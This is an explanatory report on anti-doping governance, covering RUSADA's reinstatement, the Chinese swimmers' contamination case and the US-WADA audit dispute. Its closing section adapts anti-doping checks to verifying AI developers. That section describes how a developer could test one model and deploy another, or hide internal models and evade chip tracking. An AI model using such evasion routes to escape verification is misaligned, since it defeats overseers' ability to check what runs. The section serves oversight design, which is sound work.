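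WADA could have reduced the burden on athletes by searching for the names itself. But because data had been deleted, a clean record would have proved little, and an athlete whose data had been altered might have had no part in it. One of the witnesses, the swimmer Andrei Minakov, was 18, so he was 13 at most when the laboratory's cover-up ended. For someone his age, a condition based on recent tests would have been more useful than one based on old laboratory files.

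CCES, Canada's anti-doping body, called the ruling generous and thought the case required a much stiffer penalty. RUSADA (2021) said the panel's findings on the data were flawed and one-sided, but it did not appeal.

RUSADA's fine could not exceed 100,000 dollars, a trivial amount for a state that wants to protect its Olympic champions. CAS also made RUSADA's return conditional on repaying the 1.27 million dollars that WADA had already spent on the investigation by September 2019. WADA staff had worked at least 6,000 hours on it by then.

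CAS also weakened the conditions meant to protect RUSADA from the state. WADA had wanted reinstatement to depend on the absence of outside interference. The panel limited the conditions to things within RUSADA's control, and instead required RUSADA's director general to report every quarter that nobody had interfered. An international observer also had to stay on the agency's supervisory board.

Reporting interference may be risky for an agency's director. Yuriy Ganus, who took over RUSADA in 2017, had written publicly that "we were betrayed" by those responsible for getting Russian sport out of the crisis. In August 2020 the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees, which had founded the agency, dismissed him. Play the Game (2020), a Danish initiative that promotes ethics in sport, reports that the official reason was excessive spending on taxis but leaves open whether the real reason was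 his outspokenness.

### Was the deal worth it?

Despite the damage, the data had led to more than 220 sanctions by late 2023, according to eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration*. WADA had selected 298 cases for closer investigation, and federations could combine the surviving records with new analyses of the stored samples.

The best argument for the 2018 deal is that WADA would probably have lost many of these cases if it had kept RUSADA out and waited. By breaking its promise, Russia also gave WADA its first chance to use the new penalties against the country.

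The opponents were still right about the order of events. All the changes that investigators could date were made after the vote, between November 2018 and January 2019, and CAS accepted that nobody will know how many dopers escaped because of the deletions. WADA could have delayed reinstatement until experts had authenticated the data, although Russia might have refused. The outcome was tolerable largely because a whistleblower had already taken a copy of the data out of the country. If WADA had depended on the Russian version, it might have charged fewer athletes and treated the forged messages as evidence against its main witness.

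### Repairs outside Russia

Sports bodies and governments also tried to fix weaknesses that other countries could exploit. The most obvious was the sample bottle, which the FSB had learned to open. The Swiss manufacturer Berlinger released a redesigned version in September 2017, but in January 2018 the accredited laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open the new bottles by hand after freezing them. Berlinger stopped making them, and the organisers of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, which began a few weeks later, went back to an earlier model.

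The failed redesign was in some ways encouraging, because this time a laboratory found the fault and reported it within months. A security service could still find another method, but using bottles from competing manufacturers should at least prevent one method from working everywhere.

In response to the corruption around Lamine Diack, the international athletics federation created the Athletics Integrity Unit in April 2017. The unit has its own board and handles tests, investigations and prosecutions without needing the president's approval. An adviser like Habib Cissé could no longer simply ask the federation's staff for the list of pending Russian cases. The federation still pays for the unit, so the unit's independence depends partly on a secure budget.

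In 2019 the unit charged senior officials of the Russian athletics federation with helping the high jumper Danil Lysenko use forged medical documents to excuse whereabouts failures. The Russian federation admitted the offence, and the international federation fined it 10 million dollars, half of it suspended. The Russian federation missed the deadline and paid only after the international federation threatened to expel it. Even the unsuspended half was 50 times the largest fine that WADA could seek from RUSADA.

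Smaller federations can't afford such a unit, but they can hire the International Testing Agency (ITA). The IOC supported the agency's creation and directed to it a 15 million dollar contribution that the IOC had demanded from the Russian Olympic Committee in December 2017. When a federation delegates its programme to the ITA, its own staff no longer choose whom to test or which results to pursue. But the federation is still the customer and can choose to buy only a small programme. The ITA's founding board included representatives of the IOC and the federations, so the agency is more independent of any single sport than of the Olympic movement as a whole.

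The Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act of December 2020 added American criminal penalties for doping conspiracies, with prison terms of up to ten years. American courts can apply it to schemes abroad if American athletes take part in the competition and the event has certain commercial links to the United States. Sports bodies still handle athletes who only dope themselves. WADA objected to applying the law outside the United States, and pointed out that it did not cover the big American professional and college leagues.

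The first person convicted under the act was Eric Lira, a Texas therapist who had supplied drugs to the Nigerian sprinter Blessing Okagbare before the Tokyo Games. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to three months in prison. The act cannot apply to what happened in Sochi, and a Russian official who stays in Russia faces little risk of punishment under it.

### Still non-compliant

RUSADA kept testing and judging athletes after the CAS ruling, because WADA had not asked for another agency to replace it. In December 2021 it took a sample from the figure skater Kamila Valieva, who was 15. The Stockholm laboratory did not report a banned heart drug in the sample until February 2022, a day after she had helped Russia win the team event in Beijing. RUSADA's disciplinary panel lifted her suspension within a day and later decided that she was not at fault. WADA appealed, and in January 2024 CAS banned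 her for four years. Nobody had hidden the positive result, and WADA could appeal to have the lenient verdict corrected, though this took nearly two years.

CAS's penalties expired in December 2022, but RUSADA did not automatically become compliant. WADA still had to confirm that RUSADA had met the conditions for its return. An audit in September 2022 had also found a separate problem with Russia's federal sports law. RUSADA disputed this, so WADA took a second case to CAS in November 2023.

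Part of the difficulty is that the state still writes the rules. The Council of Europe's *Evaluation Report of the Monitoring Group (T-DO)* (2022), based on a visit to Moscow in September 2021, found that Russia had no separate anti-doping law. The sports ministry, whose deputy minister had once chosen which positive tests to hide, approved the country's anti-doping rules and could change the ones RUSADA had to apply. RUSADA had no seat on the government commission that deals with the UNESCO convention. None of this proves interference, and the evaluators judged that Russia met several of its treaty commitments.

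Russia also stopped paying WADA. eNCA reports that Russia and Belarus told the agency in 2023 that they would withhold their yearly contributions, together worth 1.3 million dollars. The matching rule could double WADA's loss.

By then the war in Ukraine had replaced doping as the main reason for excluding Russians. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the IOC urged federations to keep them out, and in October 2023 it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee for taking in sports bodies from occupied Ukrainian territory. It provisionally lifted the suspension in July 2026. According to Michigan Public's *The IOC clears the way for Russian athletes to return to Olympic competition* (2026), the IOC was satisfied that the committee had distanced itself from those bodies. Each federation still decides whether to admit Russians, and the Russian flag and anthem are still barred for now.

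So a decision about territory opened the way for Russia to return at the 2028 Los Angeles Games, while its anti-doping agency was still non-compliant. The IOC tried to compensate with extra testing. Russian athletes must pass several tests before they can compete, and the ITA is to take over assessing risks, planning tests and handling results. Tygart warned that clean athletes could again wait years for medals that dopers had taken from them.

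The ITA's involvement is a safeguard because it takes the most sensitive decisions away from RUSADA. A few tests before a competition offer much weaker protection. If each test had an 8% chance of catching a doper, as in the earlier example, five tests would catch only about a third of dopers. The tests would also reveal little about what athletes did during the years they were mostly absent from international sport.

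In November 2026 WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told Reuters in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail that trust in RUSADA was "very limited". WADA must audit RUSADA in Moscow before declaring it compliant, but Bańka would not send experts to a city under drone attack and could not say when they would go. Russian officials say conditions are secure. In the meantime, Bańka wants the ITA to do more testing inside Russia, so ITA officers may have to work in a country that WADA considers too dangerous for its own auditors.

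## The Chinese swimmers' case and the dispute over who audits WADA (2021 to 2026)

WADA can take a national agency to CAS for breaking the Code, but no outside body regularly checks whether WADA itself enforces it properly. This became a public dispute in April 2024, when the *New York Times* and ARD, the broadcaster that had exposed Russian doping, reported that 23 leading Chinese swimmers had tested positive before the Tokyo Olympics. None had received a penalty, and WADA had known about the cases for about three years.

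### The positives and the hotel kitchen

The swimmers gave their samples at a national meet in Shijiazhuang, in northern China, between 1 and 3 January 2021. The accredited laboratory in Beijing found traces of trimetazidine in 28 of the samples. Trimetazidine is a prescription heart drug that WADA bans because it may help the heart use oxygen more efficiently. A laboratory found the same drug in the skater Kamila Valieva's sample a year later.

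The laboratory entered the positives in ADAMS on 15 March, ten weeks after the meet. China's Ministry of Public Security searched the hotel where the swimmers had stayed and found traces of trimetazidine in the kitchen, including in the extractor hood, spice containers and drains. CHINADA, the national agency, concluded that contaminated food had caused all the positives. On 15 June it told WADA and the international swimming federation that it would bring no cases. It had suspended nobody and made no public announcement.

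WADA and the federation could both have appealed, but neither did. Several of the swimmers went on to win medals in Tokyo that summer.

WADA's Executive Committee learned of the case from the newspapers, according to Rahul Gupta, who sat on the committee while he ran the White House drug policy office. In *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that WADA's management had never mentioned the case at a committee meeting and later refused to promise that it would report such cases in future.

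### Why WADA did not appeal

To win an appeal, WADA would have had to persuade CAS that CHINADA was wrong. After the story broke, it gave three scientific reasons for thinking that it could not:

- The concentrations were very low, between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre.
- Some swimmers who gave several samples changed between positive and negative within days.
- The swimmers came from different regions and had different coaches, but had all stayed at the same hotel.

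The drug's manufacturer had also given WADA unpublished data on how the body clears the drug. Pandemic restrictions prevented WADA from sending its own investigators to China, and its outside lawyers advised against an appeal.

The low concentrations are the weakest of these reasons. If an ordinary dose produces 1,000 nanograms per millilitre in urine and the concentration halves every seven hours, about 1 nanogram remains after 70 hours. The same reading could come from a contaminated meal that day or a tablet three days earlier. Valieva's sample contained an estimated 2.1 nanograms, not much more than the highest Chinese reading, and CAS still banned her for four years because she could not prove how the drug had reached her.

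The changing results are better evidence. Once an athlete stops taking a drug, its concentration should fall, so a positive after a negative suggests the athlete has swallowed more. Repeated meals from a contaminated kitchen would explain this. But when the concentration is close to the lowest a laboratory can detect, a more dilute urine sample may be enough to turn a positive into a negative.

The shared hotel is the strongest reason to doubt that the swimmers were doping. If they had been, coaches from several regions would have had to give them the same drug just before a meet with testing. East Germany and Russia show that a state can organise this, but their laboratories kept positive tests out of the official record. The Beijing laboratory reported the swimmers' positives to a database that WADA could see, so a Russian-style cover-up seems unlikely.

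The contamination theory still has a serious gap, because nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. The kitchen evidence that cleared the Chinese swimmers also came from a Chinese government ministry, which collected it more than two months after the meet.

### USADA's objection

Travis Tygart, USADA's chief executive, objected to how the case was handled, and his objection would stand even if every swimmer was innocent. Under the Code, an athlete who proves contamination can escape a ban, but the anti-doping agency handling the case normally still records a violation, cancels the athlete's results from that event and publishes the decision. For a drug such as trimetazidine, the agency must also provisionally suspend the athlete, although a panel can lift the suspension if contamination seems likely.

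CHINADA skipped these steps by deciding that no violation had occurred. Tygart concluded that "China got special favoritism under the rules", as quoted in EssentiallySports' *US–WADA Rift Widens as New Details Come to Light*.

A successful appeal might not have kept anyone out of Tokyo. If CAS had accepted the contamination theory, the swimmers would have lost only their results from a minor meet in January. But the decision would have become public, and other scientists and rival teams could have examined the evidence while it was fresh. Instead, swimmers who had lost to the Chinese learned of the case three years later. The American Allison Schmitt, a member of a relay team that China beat in Tokyo, said that many of them would be haunted by that podium finish.

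The rules were less clear than Tygart suggested. The swimming federation, now called World Aquatics, had a committee review the case. The committee found no cover-up by the federation but recommended several changes to the Code. WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) lists them. One was to clarify that an agency need not suspend an athlete when contamination is the likely cause of a positive test. Another was to make agencies publish decisions even when they find no violation. Under these proposals, CHINADA would not have had to suspend the swimmers, but it would have had to publish its decision.

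### What Eric Cottier was asked

Within days of the news reports, WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, to review its conduct. He was to assess whether WADA had favoured China or given way to outside interference, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable given the file it had.

In July 2024 Cottier reported that he had found no sign of favouritism or interference and that the decision was reasonable on both the facts and the rules. His full report in September was more critical of how CHINADA and WADA had handled the case. Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, an agency report, says that an independent investigation cleared WADA's conduct. That is fair but incomplete, because Cottier was not asked to reinvestigate the kitchen or to decide whether CHINADA had complied with the Code. He found WADA's decision defensible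 on the evidence it had, but did not establish whether that evidence was true.

Gupta objects that Cottier found significant deficiencies in CHINADA's work but did not pursue them, although members of the Executive Committee had asked him to. Gupta also complains that WADA's management effectively imposed Cottier on its governing bodies without giving them a fair chance to consider anyone else.

Critics also pointed to Cottier's ties to Jacques Antenen, who had audited WADA's investigations department. Antenen had led Vaud's investigating magistrates and later its police (ITA, 2025), so the two men came from the same small justice system. Antenen has chaired the ITA since January 2026, after vetting led by a panel that WADA appointed. None of this shows that Cottier reached the wrong answer. But WADA chose both the reviewer and the questions, and it could have avoided much of the suspicion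 by letting governments and athletes choose them.

There is even disagreement about whether the final report makes recommendations. Gupta quotes Cottier as having "decided not to make any recommendations", but WADA's working group lists eight, numbered 6.2.1 to 6.2.8. The working group elsewhere calls them remarks and suggestions, so the disagreement may be mostly about terminology.

### Bias or poor procedure

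WADA set up the working group in September 2024 to turn the two reviews into reforms. It had four members, all from WADA's own Executive Committee, and one of them was Gupta. Most of the faults it tried to fix could have affected a case from any country:

| Weakness | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| WADA's case files had no standard summary or timeline | Templates for every case, and a formal closing memo for unusual ones |
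| WADA's investigators had no set criteria for joining a case | A ranking of cases by risk, so that investigators see the serious ones early |
| No automatic warning told WADA that a case was moving unusually slowly | An alarm in ADAMS |
| An agency could drop a positive without an outside opinion | An independent expert reviews the reasons |
| Agencies had no fixed number of days to inform or suspend an athlete | 21 days to inform the athlete after the laboratory's report, then 10 days to impose a mandatory suspension |
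| A failure to suspend was hard to challenge | A fast appeal against it |

The independent expert would have made the most difference in 2021, because someone outside China would have had to consider CHINADA's reasons for dropping the cases. The alarm would have helped less, because the working group's interim version measures only the time between a laboratory's report and the agency's decision to notify the athlete or drop the case. It could have flagged the three months CHINADA took, but not the ten weeks before the laboratory reported anything.

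WADA was also short of staff. Judging by the working group's figures, about four people handled such cases for the whole world in June 2021, when CHINADA's decision arrived. Laboratories reported 1,552 adverse findings that year, or nearly 390 per person. The number of staff has since doubled.

The public evidence for bias is thin, though poor procedure doesn't rule bias out and a badly kept file can make it harder to find. The evidence consists mainly of a lenient outcome for a powerful country and WADA's silence. WADA had a possible motive for silence other than bias, because a scandal just before the Olympics would have hurt the whole Olympic movement, whichever country's athletes were involved. Buechel and colleagues built their model around this incentive.

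Comparing many cases could show whether WADA treats powerful countries more leniently, which a single case can't settle. Suppose an auditor found 20 contamination decisions from powerful countries and 20 similar ones from weaker countries, and WADA had appealed six of the 40, all from weaker countries. If WADA treated both groups alike, the chance of all six falling in the weaker group would be about 1%. Cottier had no mandate to make this kind of comparison, but an outside audit could include one.

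### The United States stops paying

The United States government had been dissatisfied with WADA since the Russian scandal, and the swimmers' case turned this into a dispute over money. Gupta told WADA that payment of the American dues for 2024 would depend on six conditions. WADA had to:

1. carry out the working group's recommendations
2. commission an independent audit of how it performs its duties under the Code, with its own risk and audit committee taking part
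3. consult the Executive Committee before major decisions that could bring legal liability or damage its reputation
4. withdraw its legal action affecting USADA and finish an ethics case against the American government's side
5. stop preparing new penalties for governments that don't pay
6. let the United States keep its seat on the Executive Committee.

The first three conditions would have improved oversight for every country. The last three mainly protected American interests, which made it easier for WADA to treat the whole list as political pressure. WADA refused to link dues to reforms, and the United States withheld 3.6 million dollars. (WADA did drop its defamation case against USADA in February 2025.)

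Under WADA's statutes, a country that doesn't pay cannot hold a government seat on its top bodies, so Gupta lost his seat in January 2025. The rule applies to any country in arrears, though he calls his removal a unilateral, power-driven manoeuvre. In April 2025 the governments of the Americas again elected the United States to lead their regional sports council. That post normally brings a seat on the Executive Committee, but WADA refused to seat an American.

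The rule gives governments a reason to pay, but it also stopped a critic from attending Executive Committee meetings and asking questions there. The committee had known nothing about the swimmers until 2024, and the excluded critic was one of the members most likely to object to a similar case.

The IOC put pressure on the Americans too. Congress was investigating, as were federal law-enforcement officials, who could use the Rodchenkov Act. When the IOC awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it added a contract clause that, according to Gupta, lets it take the Games away if American authorities don't fully respect WADA's "supreme authority" in doping cases. A clause that punishes a country for investigating WADA would be hard to reconcile with outside scrutiny, although the IOC could reply that no host should be able to overrule the Code.

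### Is WADA already audited?

In February 2026 President Trump signed a spending law that made the demand for an audit a legal condition. AP reports that the law sets aside 3.7 million dollars for WADA but withholds the money until an audit by "external anti-doping experts and experienced independent auditors" shows that WADA's Executive Committee and Foundation Board are carrying out their duties. Both parties in Congress supported the demand.

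WADA's president, Witold Bańka, rejected it at the Milan Cortina Winter Olympics two days later. He said that he knew of no other international organisation with such strong auditing. WADA's list of existing checks, as Hindustan Times reports it, has four parts, but they mostly answer other questions:

| Existing check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of the accounts by the firm PwC | Whether the financial statements are reliable | Whether WADA should have appealed a case |
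| Risk and audit committee, formed in 2022 | Which dangers the Foundation Board should address | How WADA looks to someone it did not appoint |
| Internal auditor, engaged in 2025 | Whether staff follow WADA's own procedures | Whether those procedures are good enough |
| Certification of WADA's compliance monitoring under an international standard | Whether WADA monitors national agencies in a consistent way | Whether it reaches the right conclusion about a powerful one |

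WADA could have had perfect accounts in 2021 and still been wrong about the swimmers, so Bańka's list doesn't answer the American demand. Tygart called an outside audit elementary, and Lrytas' *Už olimpinės širmos* (2026) quotes him asking what else WADA was afraid the audit would reveal. His question goes too far, because an organisation can refuse a condition simply to avoid setting a precedent.

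WADA's worry about the precedent is reasonable. It argued that chaos would follow if every government attached conditions to its dues, and that governments had agreed to pay unconditionally when WADA was founded. Russia, for instance, could offer to pay the dues it owes in return for RUSADA's reinstatement. The American law also gives one government a large say in whether the audit is good enough.

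But WADA could reject the condition and still commission the audit. Its Foundation Board could agree on the questions, choose auditors with no past work for WADA or its critics, and publish the result in full. The United States might still refuse to pay, but its argument would be much weaker.

WADA has considered a rule that could bar government officials from major events if their country deliberately withholds its dues. For American officials, the most obvious event would be the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Carveth reports that the Executive Committee put off a decision in March 2026. CAS imposed a similar ban on Russian officials over the falsified laboratory data, but a ban meant to collect unpaid dues would be much harder to justify, particularly when the country withholding them is asking for an audit of WADA.

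### The position after November 2026

By November 2026 the United States owed 11.4 million dollars for three years. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) gives the amounts:

| Year | Unpaid American dues (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,624,983 |
| 2025 | 3,842,482 |
| 2026 | 3,957,756 |
| Total | 11,425,221 |

The matching rule could in principle double the loss to almost 23 million dollars. Other governments have covered part of the gap with extra contributions.

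WADA's account of its finances has become gloomier. In February Bańka called the agency "financially very stable". In November its chief operating officer, Stuart Kemp, told the Foundation Board that the risk and audit committee now considered finances the biggest risk, and that WADA had cut some of the research grants it planned for 2026. WADA ran a deficit of 3.1 million dollars in 2024 and left some jobs unfilled in 2025.

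The board nevertheless approved a budget for 2027 with an expected operating income of 56.3 million dollars. (Some reports gave 58.3 million, but 56.3 million is WADA's own figure.) Sportal.bg's *Ще борят допинга с над 50 млн. долара догодина* puts planned operating costs at 53.4 million, and WADA expects to add only about half a million dollars to its reserves.

WADA describes the budget as an 8.5% increase over its latest forecast for 2026, which works out at about 51.9 million dollars. Mail.ru's *WADA обнародовало размер взноса России за 2026 год* gives the budget announced for 2026 as 54.5 million dollars, and the increase over that figure is only about 3%.

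Neither side has given way on the audit, but they are still talking. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, said the agency and the US government had exchanged letters in the two weeks before the meeting, and asked other governments to encourage the Americans to return. WADA is due to elect a new president in 2028, so the dispute may continue after the people who started it have left office.

### What makes a national agency independent

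The swimmers' case also raised an older problem with national agencies. A few weeks before the Olympics, CHINADA had to decide whether to charge some of China's best athletes. China set up the agency under its General Administration of Sport, the government body also responsible for winning medals.

The Code has gradually become stricter about the independence of national agencies. The 2015 version required them to be independent in their operational decisions but didn't specify from whom. Since 2021 the Code has required independence from both sport and government. Nobody may take part in an agency's operational decisions while also helping to run a sports federation, a national Olympic committee or a government department responsible for sport or anti-doping. This should keep a deputy sports minister, for example, out of decisions about whom to test and which positives to pursue.

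The rule allows governments to fund agencies, and most agencies could not survive without public money. It can't stop a minister from making an informal phone call. In Russia, Yuri Nagornykh obtained athletes' names from RUSADA without holding a post there. An agency's director is better protected if the government can't dismiss them easily or cut the budget during a case, but these protections depend largely on national law.

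World Aquatics' committee proposed making out-of-competition tests independent of both national agencies and local laboratories. WADA's working group acknowledged that athletes see a conflict of interest when agencies supervise their own country's competitors, but it recommended only another working group, which was to report before the world anti-doping conference in December 2025.

There are practical reasons to be cautious about moving tests from national agencies to an international body. National agencies know their own athletes, speak the language and can send an officer at short notice. An international body would need years to build up the same knowledge, and its officers would still need visas. The move could also replace one conflict of interest with another if sports federations controlled the international body. Leaders of 17 national agencies warned about this in Copenhagen in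 August 2016, after the first McLaren report, and called for sports organisations to give up control of testing and investigations. The agencies, many of which belong to the Institute of National Anti-Doping Organisations (iNADO), had a good argument but were also defending their own role.

Stricter rules have little effect if countries don't adopt them. In December 2026, less than a month before the revised Code was to take effect, Bańka said in an interview that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it (Euronews, *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026).

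### Testing at a home Olympics

A national agency's conflict of interest is greatest when its country hosts the Games, because medals won at home matter most to the government that funds the agency. A June 2026 recommendation would bar the host country's agency from choosing whom to test at a major event. In November WADA's board approved similar restrictions for the Olympics and Paralympics. A Mile A Minute reports that they limit the host agency's role in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test.

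The next Summer Games are in Los Angeles, so USADA will be among the first agencies affected, and Americans may suspect retaliation because it is WADA's loudest critic. But if agencies with good reputations were exempt, RUSADA could easily have qualified before 2014, when its testing figures compared well with those of other countries. An honest agency would also find it easier to give up choosing which athletes to test than to prove to every visiting team that it chose fairly.

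The change removes one opportunity for favouritism, but it would not have stopped the fraud in Sochi, where the Russians replaced the urine after athletes gave their samples. A host agency may still test its own athletes at home in the months before the Games, when most doping would happen. To reduce that risk, another body would have to plan some of those earlier tests as well.

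## Which anti-doping checks have counterparts for AI developers (2023 to 2026)

### What rival developers might promise

Anti-doping checks serve rivals who would hold back if they could trust each other to do the same, and some AI developers now say they are in this position. Lawfare quotes Anthropic, a leading developer, as expecting to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did so too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's statement fits the stag hunt better, since the company claims to prefer joint restraint to a race and to doubt only whether its rivals would hold back. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according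 to a report by the think tank IFP.

The promises could take several forms. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors.

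The companies' actual joint commitment is weaker. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

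Each AI developer has reason to doubt the others, because a rival could train a larger model than it admits, or have one version tested and use another. Anthropic recently announced that it had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to delay its own training would probably want better evidence.

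The idea that developers should demonstrate compliance to one another goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Researchers have since looked for models in other fields, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons with nuclear safeguards, civil aviation, climate science and financial standards. Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal based on anti-doping, so these pairings are the author's own:

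| Check in sport | Counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Whereabouts filing | Declaring data centres and planned training runs |
| Chain of custody | Records showing that the model tested is the model in use |
| B sample | A second evaluation |
| Stored samples | Preserved model versions and logs |
| Biological passport | Continuous accounting of computing use |

Most of the methods come from papers about treaties between states, so they have to allow for a cheat with a government's resources. Some should be easier to apply to companies in one country, where the government can compel access.

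### Declaring data centres and training runs

A data centre is easier to find than an athlete because it stays in one place, but the specialised chips inside it can be moved. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors could do this with existing technology if they were allowed to enter the sites.

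Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so this method may need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

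Inspectors could check a large site without examining every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at short notice and random times, with random samples of chips. If an operator had tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If it had altered only 100, the chance would fall to 26%. Tampering also doesn't disappear on its own within a few days, the way a drug clears from an athlete's body.

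A useful filing would have to cover planned work as well as buildings. A developer could tell an attestor (a body that examines developers and states whether they have kept a commitment) when each large training run would start, how many chips it would use and for how long. With such a filing, an attestor could have confirmed Anthropic's delay. Developers, like athletes, would need to be able to correct their filings, since training plans change often.

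Undeclared work is a much bigger problem in AI development than in sport. An athlete who hides from testers all year still has to appear at a competition to win anything, but a developer could train a model at a secret site and use it without telling anyone where it came from. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also warns that a developer could finish a project in an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer.

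Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. This is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. An attestor would then have to watch fairly small data centres too.

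Declarations are least useful for research that needs little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research requires relatively few chips and seems harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties restricted. It suggests warrants modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever demanded one, whereas WADA's testers visit athletes every day. An attestor would probably need to make routine visits too, so that an inspection didn't amount to a public accusation.

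### Proving which model the evaluators tested

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a different one. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing system for advanced AI, says a firm might have a commercial motive to do this if it found, after approval, that its model performed better without some of its safety training.

The digital counterpart of a numbered bottle is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. A model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Changing any weight changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An evaluator could record the hash of the model it tested, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the model serving customers.

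This works only if the inspector knows that the hash came from the model in use. A dishonest developer could calculate it from a stored copy of the approved model while running a different model on its servers. Scher and Thiergart propose a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and can report what it has loaded. If evaluators and customers both receive answers from such an environment, its signed reports can show that both groups are served by the same code and weights. In 2024 the two researchers expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

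*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that, without secure hardware, an outsider can test whether an unverified service gives answers like those of a verified copy of the same model. *Certified Safe* explains that this is difficult because models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies can give different answers. Repeating many questions could reveal that a developer had substituted a much weaker or stronger model, but would probably miss a change that affects only rare requests, which could be the dangerous ones.

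Requiring an exact match can also be a mistake. Developers update their models often, and a strict rule would require a new evaluation after every trivial change. It would also miss cases where the weights stay the same but the product becomes more dangerous because the developer has removed a filter or given the model access to new tools. The custody record would therefore have to cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, and the promise would have to define which changes require another test.

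Models that a company uses only internally are easier to hide, because no customer could notice that they differed from the tested version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considered it increasingly unlikely that firms would spend huge sums on a model they couldn't release. That argument looks weaker since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for faster progress. On his account, an unreleased model can be among a company's most valuable.

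### A second evaluation

The B sample protects innocent athletes because a positive result stands only if both bottles test positive. An attestor would also need to avoid false accusations, but it would have more reason to worry about wrongly passing a dangerous model.

Suppose an evaluation detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time when the model has it, and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when it doesn't. If two evaluations make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how the attestor combines them:

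| Rule for failing a model | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation finds the capability | 70% | 5% |
| Both of two evaluations must find it | 49% | 0.25% |
| Either of two evaluations is enough | 91% | 9.75% |

The B-sample rule, in the second row, would let more than half of the dangerous models pass. The rule in the third row suits an attestor better, provided that a failure leads to a delay and closer examination instead of an immediate penalty. Under that rule, the second team has to test models that passed the first evaluation, whereas anti-doping laboratories normally don't open the B sample when the A sample is negative.

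Tests are in one respect easier to repeat on an AI model than on a urine sample, which runs out. A developer can copy a model exactly, so any number of teams can test the same version. The developer may resist giving several teams access, though, because the weights are valuable and each additional copy could be stolen. The teams could avoid handling the weights by working on the developer's own computers, but they would then need the identity checks described above.

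Independence is harder to achieve. Two teams that ask a model the same questions will miss the same capability, much as a laboratory that misreads a harmless compound in an athlete's A sample may misread it again in the B sample. A second team should therefore choose its own methods. Its result may then differ because its methods are better, because the model's answers vary at random, or because it tested a different version of the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats controlling this random variation as one of the technical problems verifiers need to solve.

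Of the five counterparts, this one needs the least new equipment, because developers can already let an outside team test a model. But Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages, so a second team may agree with the first only because neither knows how to find the capability.

### Preserved versions and logs

Unlike frozen urine, a preserved model doesn't decay, and testing doesn't use it up. If evaluators find a better way to reveal dangerous capabilities in 2028, they can try it on a model from 2026, as long as the developer has kept the weights and the software needed to run them.

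The developer can keep the weights and give the attestor only their hash. Years later, the developer presents the file, and the attestor checks that its hash matches. This keeps trade secrets inside the company but still prevents the developer from substituting another file.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends this idea to a data centre's activity. Equipment that the verifier trusts would capture all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, hash it and record the time. If the verifier later asked about a particular period, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method is a research proposal, and it doesn't determine whether the declared work was allowed. It also can't detect a data centre that isn't connected to the equipment.

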